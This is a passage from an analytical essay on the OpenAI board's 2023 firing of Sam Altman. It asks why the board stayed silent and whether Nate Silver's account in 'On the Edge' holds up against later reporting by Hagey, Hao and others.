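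Toner has defended the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board as soon as he had any inkling of the plan. That is a reasonable argument for acting without warning that Friday. A comment under Mowshowitz's *OpenAI* post on the battle for the board supports it, since Altman had reportedly sent his email reprimanding Toner to other people at the company instead of to her. But the argument does not explain why the board stayed silent afterward. Hagey reports that the directors felt unable to reveal how much of their evidence came from Murati, whom they had just made interim chief executive and who was soon demanding their reasons along with everyone else. But Toner had discovered the discrepancy in the GPT-4 approvals herself, so the board could have told the staff about it on Friday afternoon without exposing anybody.

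Platformer asked whether it would have mattered if people had known the board's reasons at the time. The outcome might have been the same, since employees would still have had shares to protect and an offer from Microsoft. But they would have found it harder to organize a revolt against a board with a documented complaint than against one that refused to explain itself.

### What Silver could have known, and whether he has changed his mind

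*On the Edge* came out in August 2024, too early to draw on Hagey, Hao, Sutskever's testimony or Farrow. Toner's podcast interview probably came too late as well, given how long publishers need to print a hardback. But the broad pattern was already public. Before the end of 2023, reporters had described the dispute over Toner's paper and complaints from senior staff, as the comments under Mowshowitz's *OpenAI* show. Gwern's bibliography includes a December 2023 article by Deepa Seetharaman and colleagues, with a headline stating that Altman had lost the confidence of top leaders in all three organizations he had directed. Reports of Murati's role and the announcement about WilmerHale followed in March 2024. Silver could have known that people close to Altman distrusted him, though not about the three enhancements to GPT-4.

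When Silver called the affair "banal" in September 2024, Toner's allegation that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes had been public for more than three months. Silver's explanation, a lack of transparency, covers that allegation, but "banal" does not suit it. He had also told Wiblin that critics on the left who see self-interest in everything Altman says misunderstand a "tribe of nerds" who are, for the most part, "pretty truth seeking". That may be a fair generalization, but the later evidence makes Altman a poor example of it.

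Silver wrote a new preface for the paperback, which came out in August 2025, less than three months after Hagey's and Hao's books. He told ChinaTalk around that time that *On the Edge* was his best work. He has since become less patient with the AI labs' gamble and more skeptical of Altman's motives for posting, but he is not known to have revised his account of the firing, in the preface or anywhere else.
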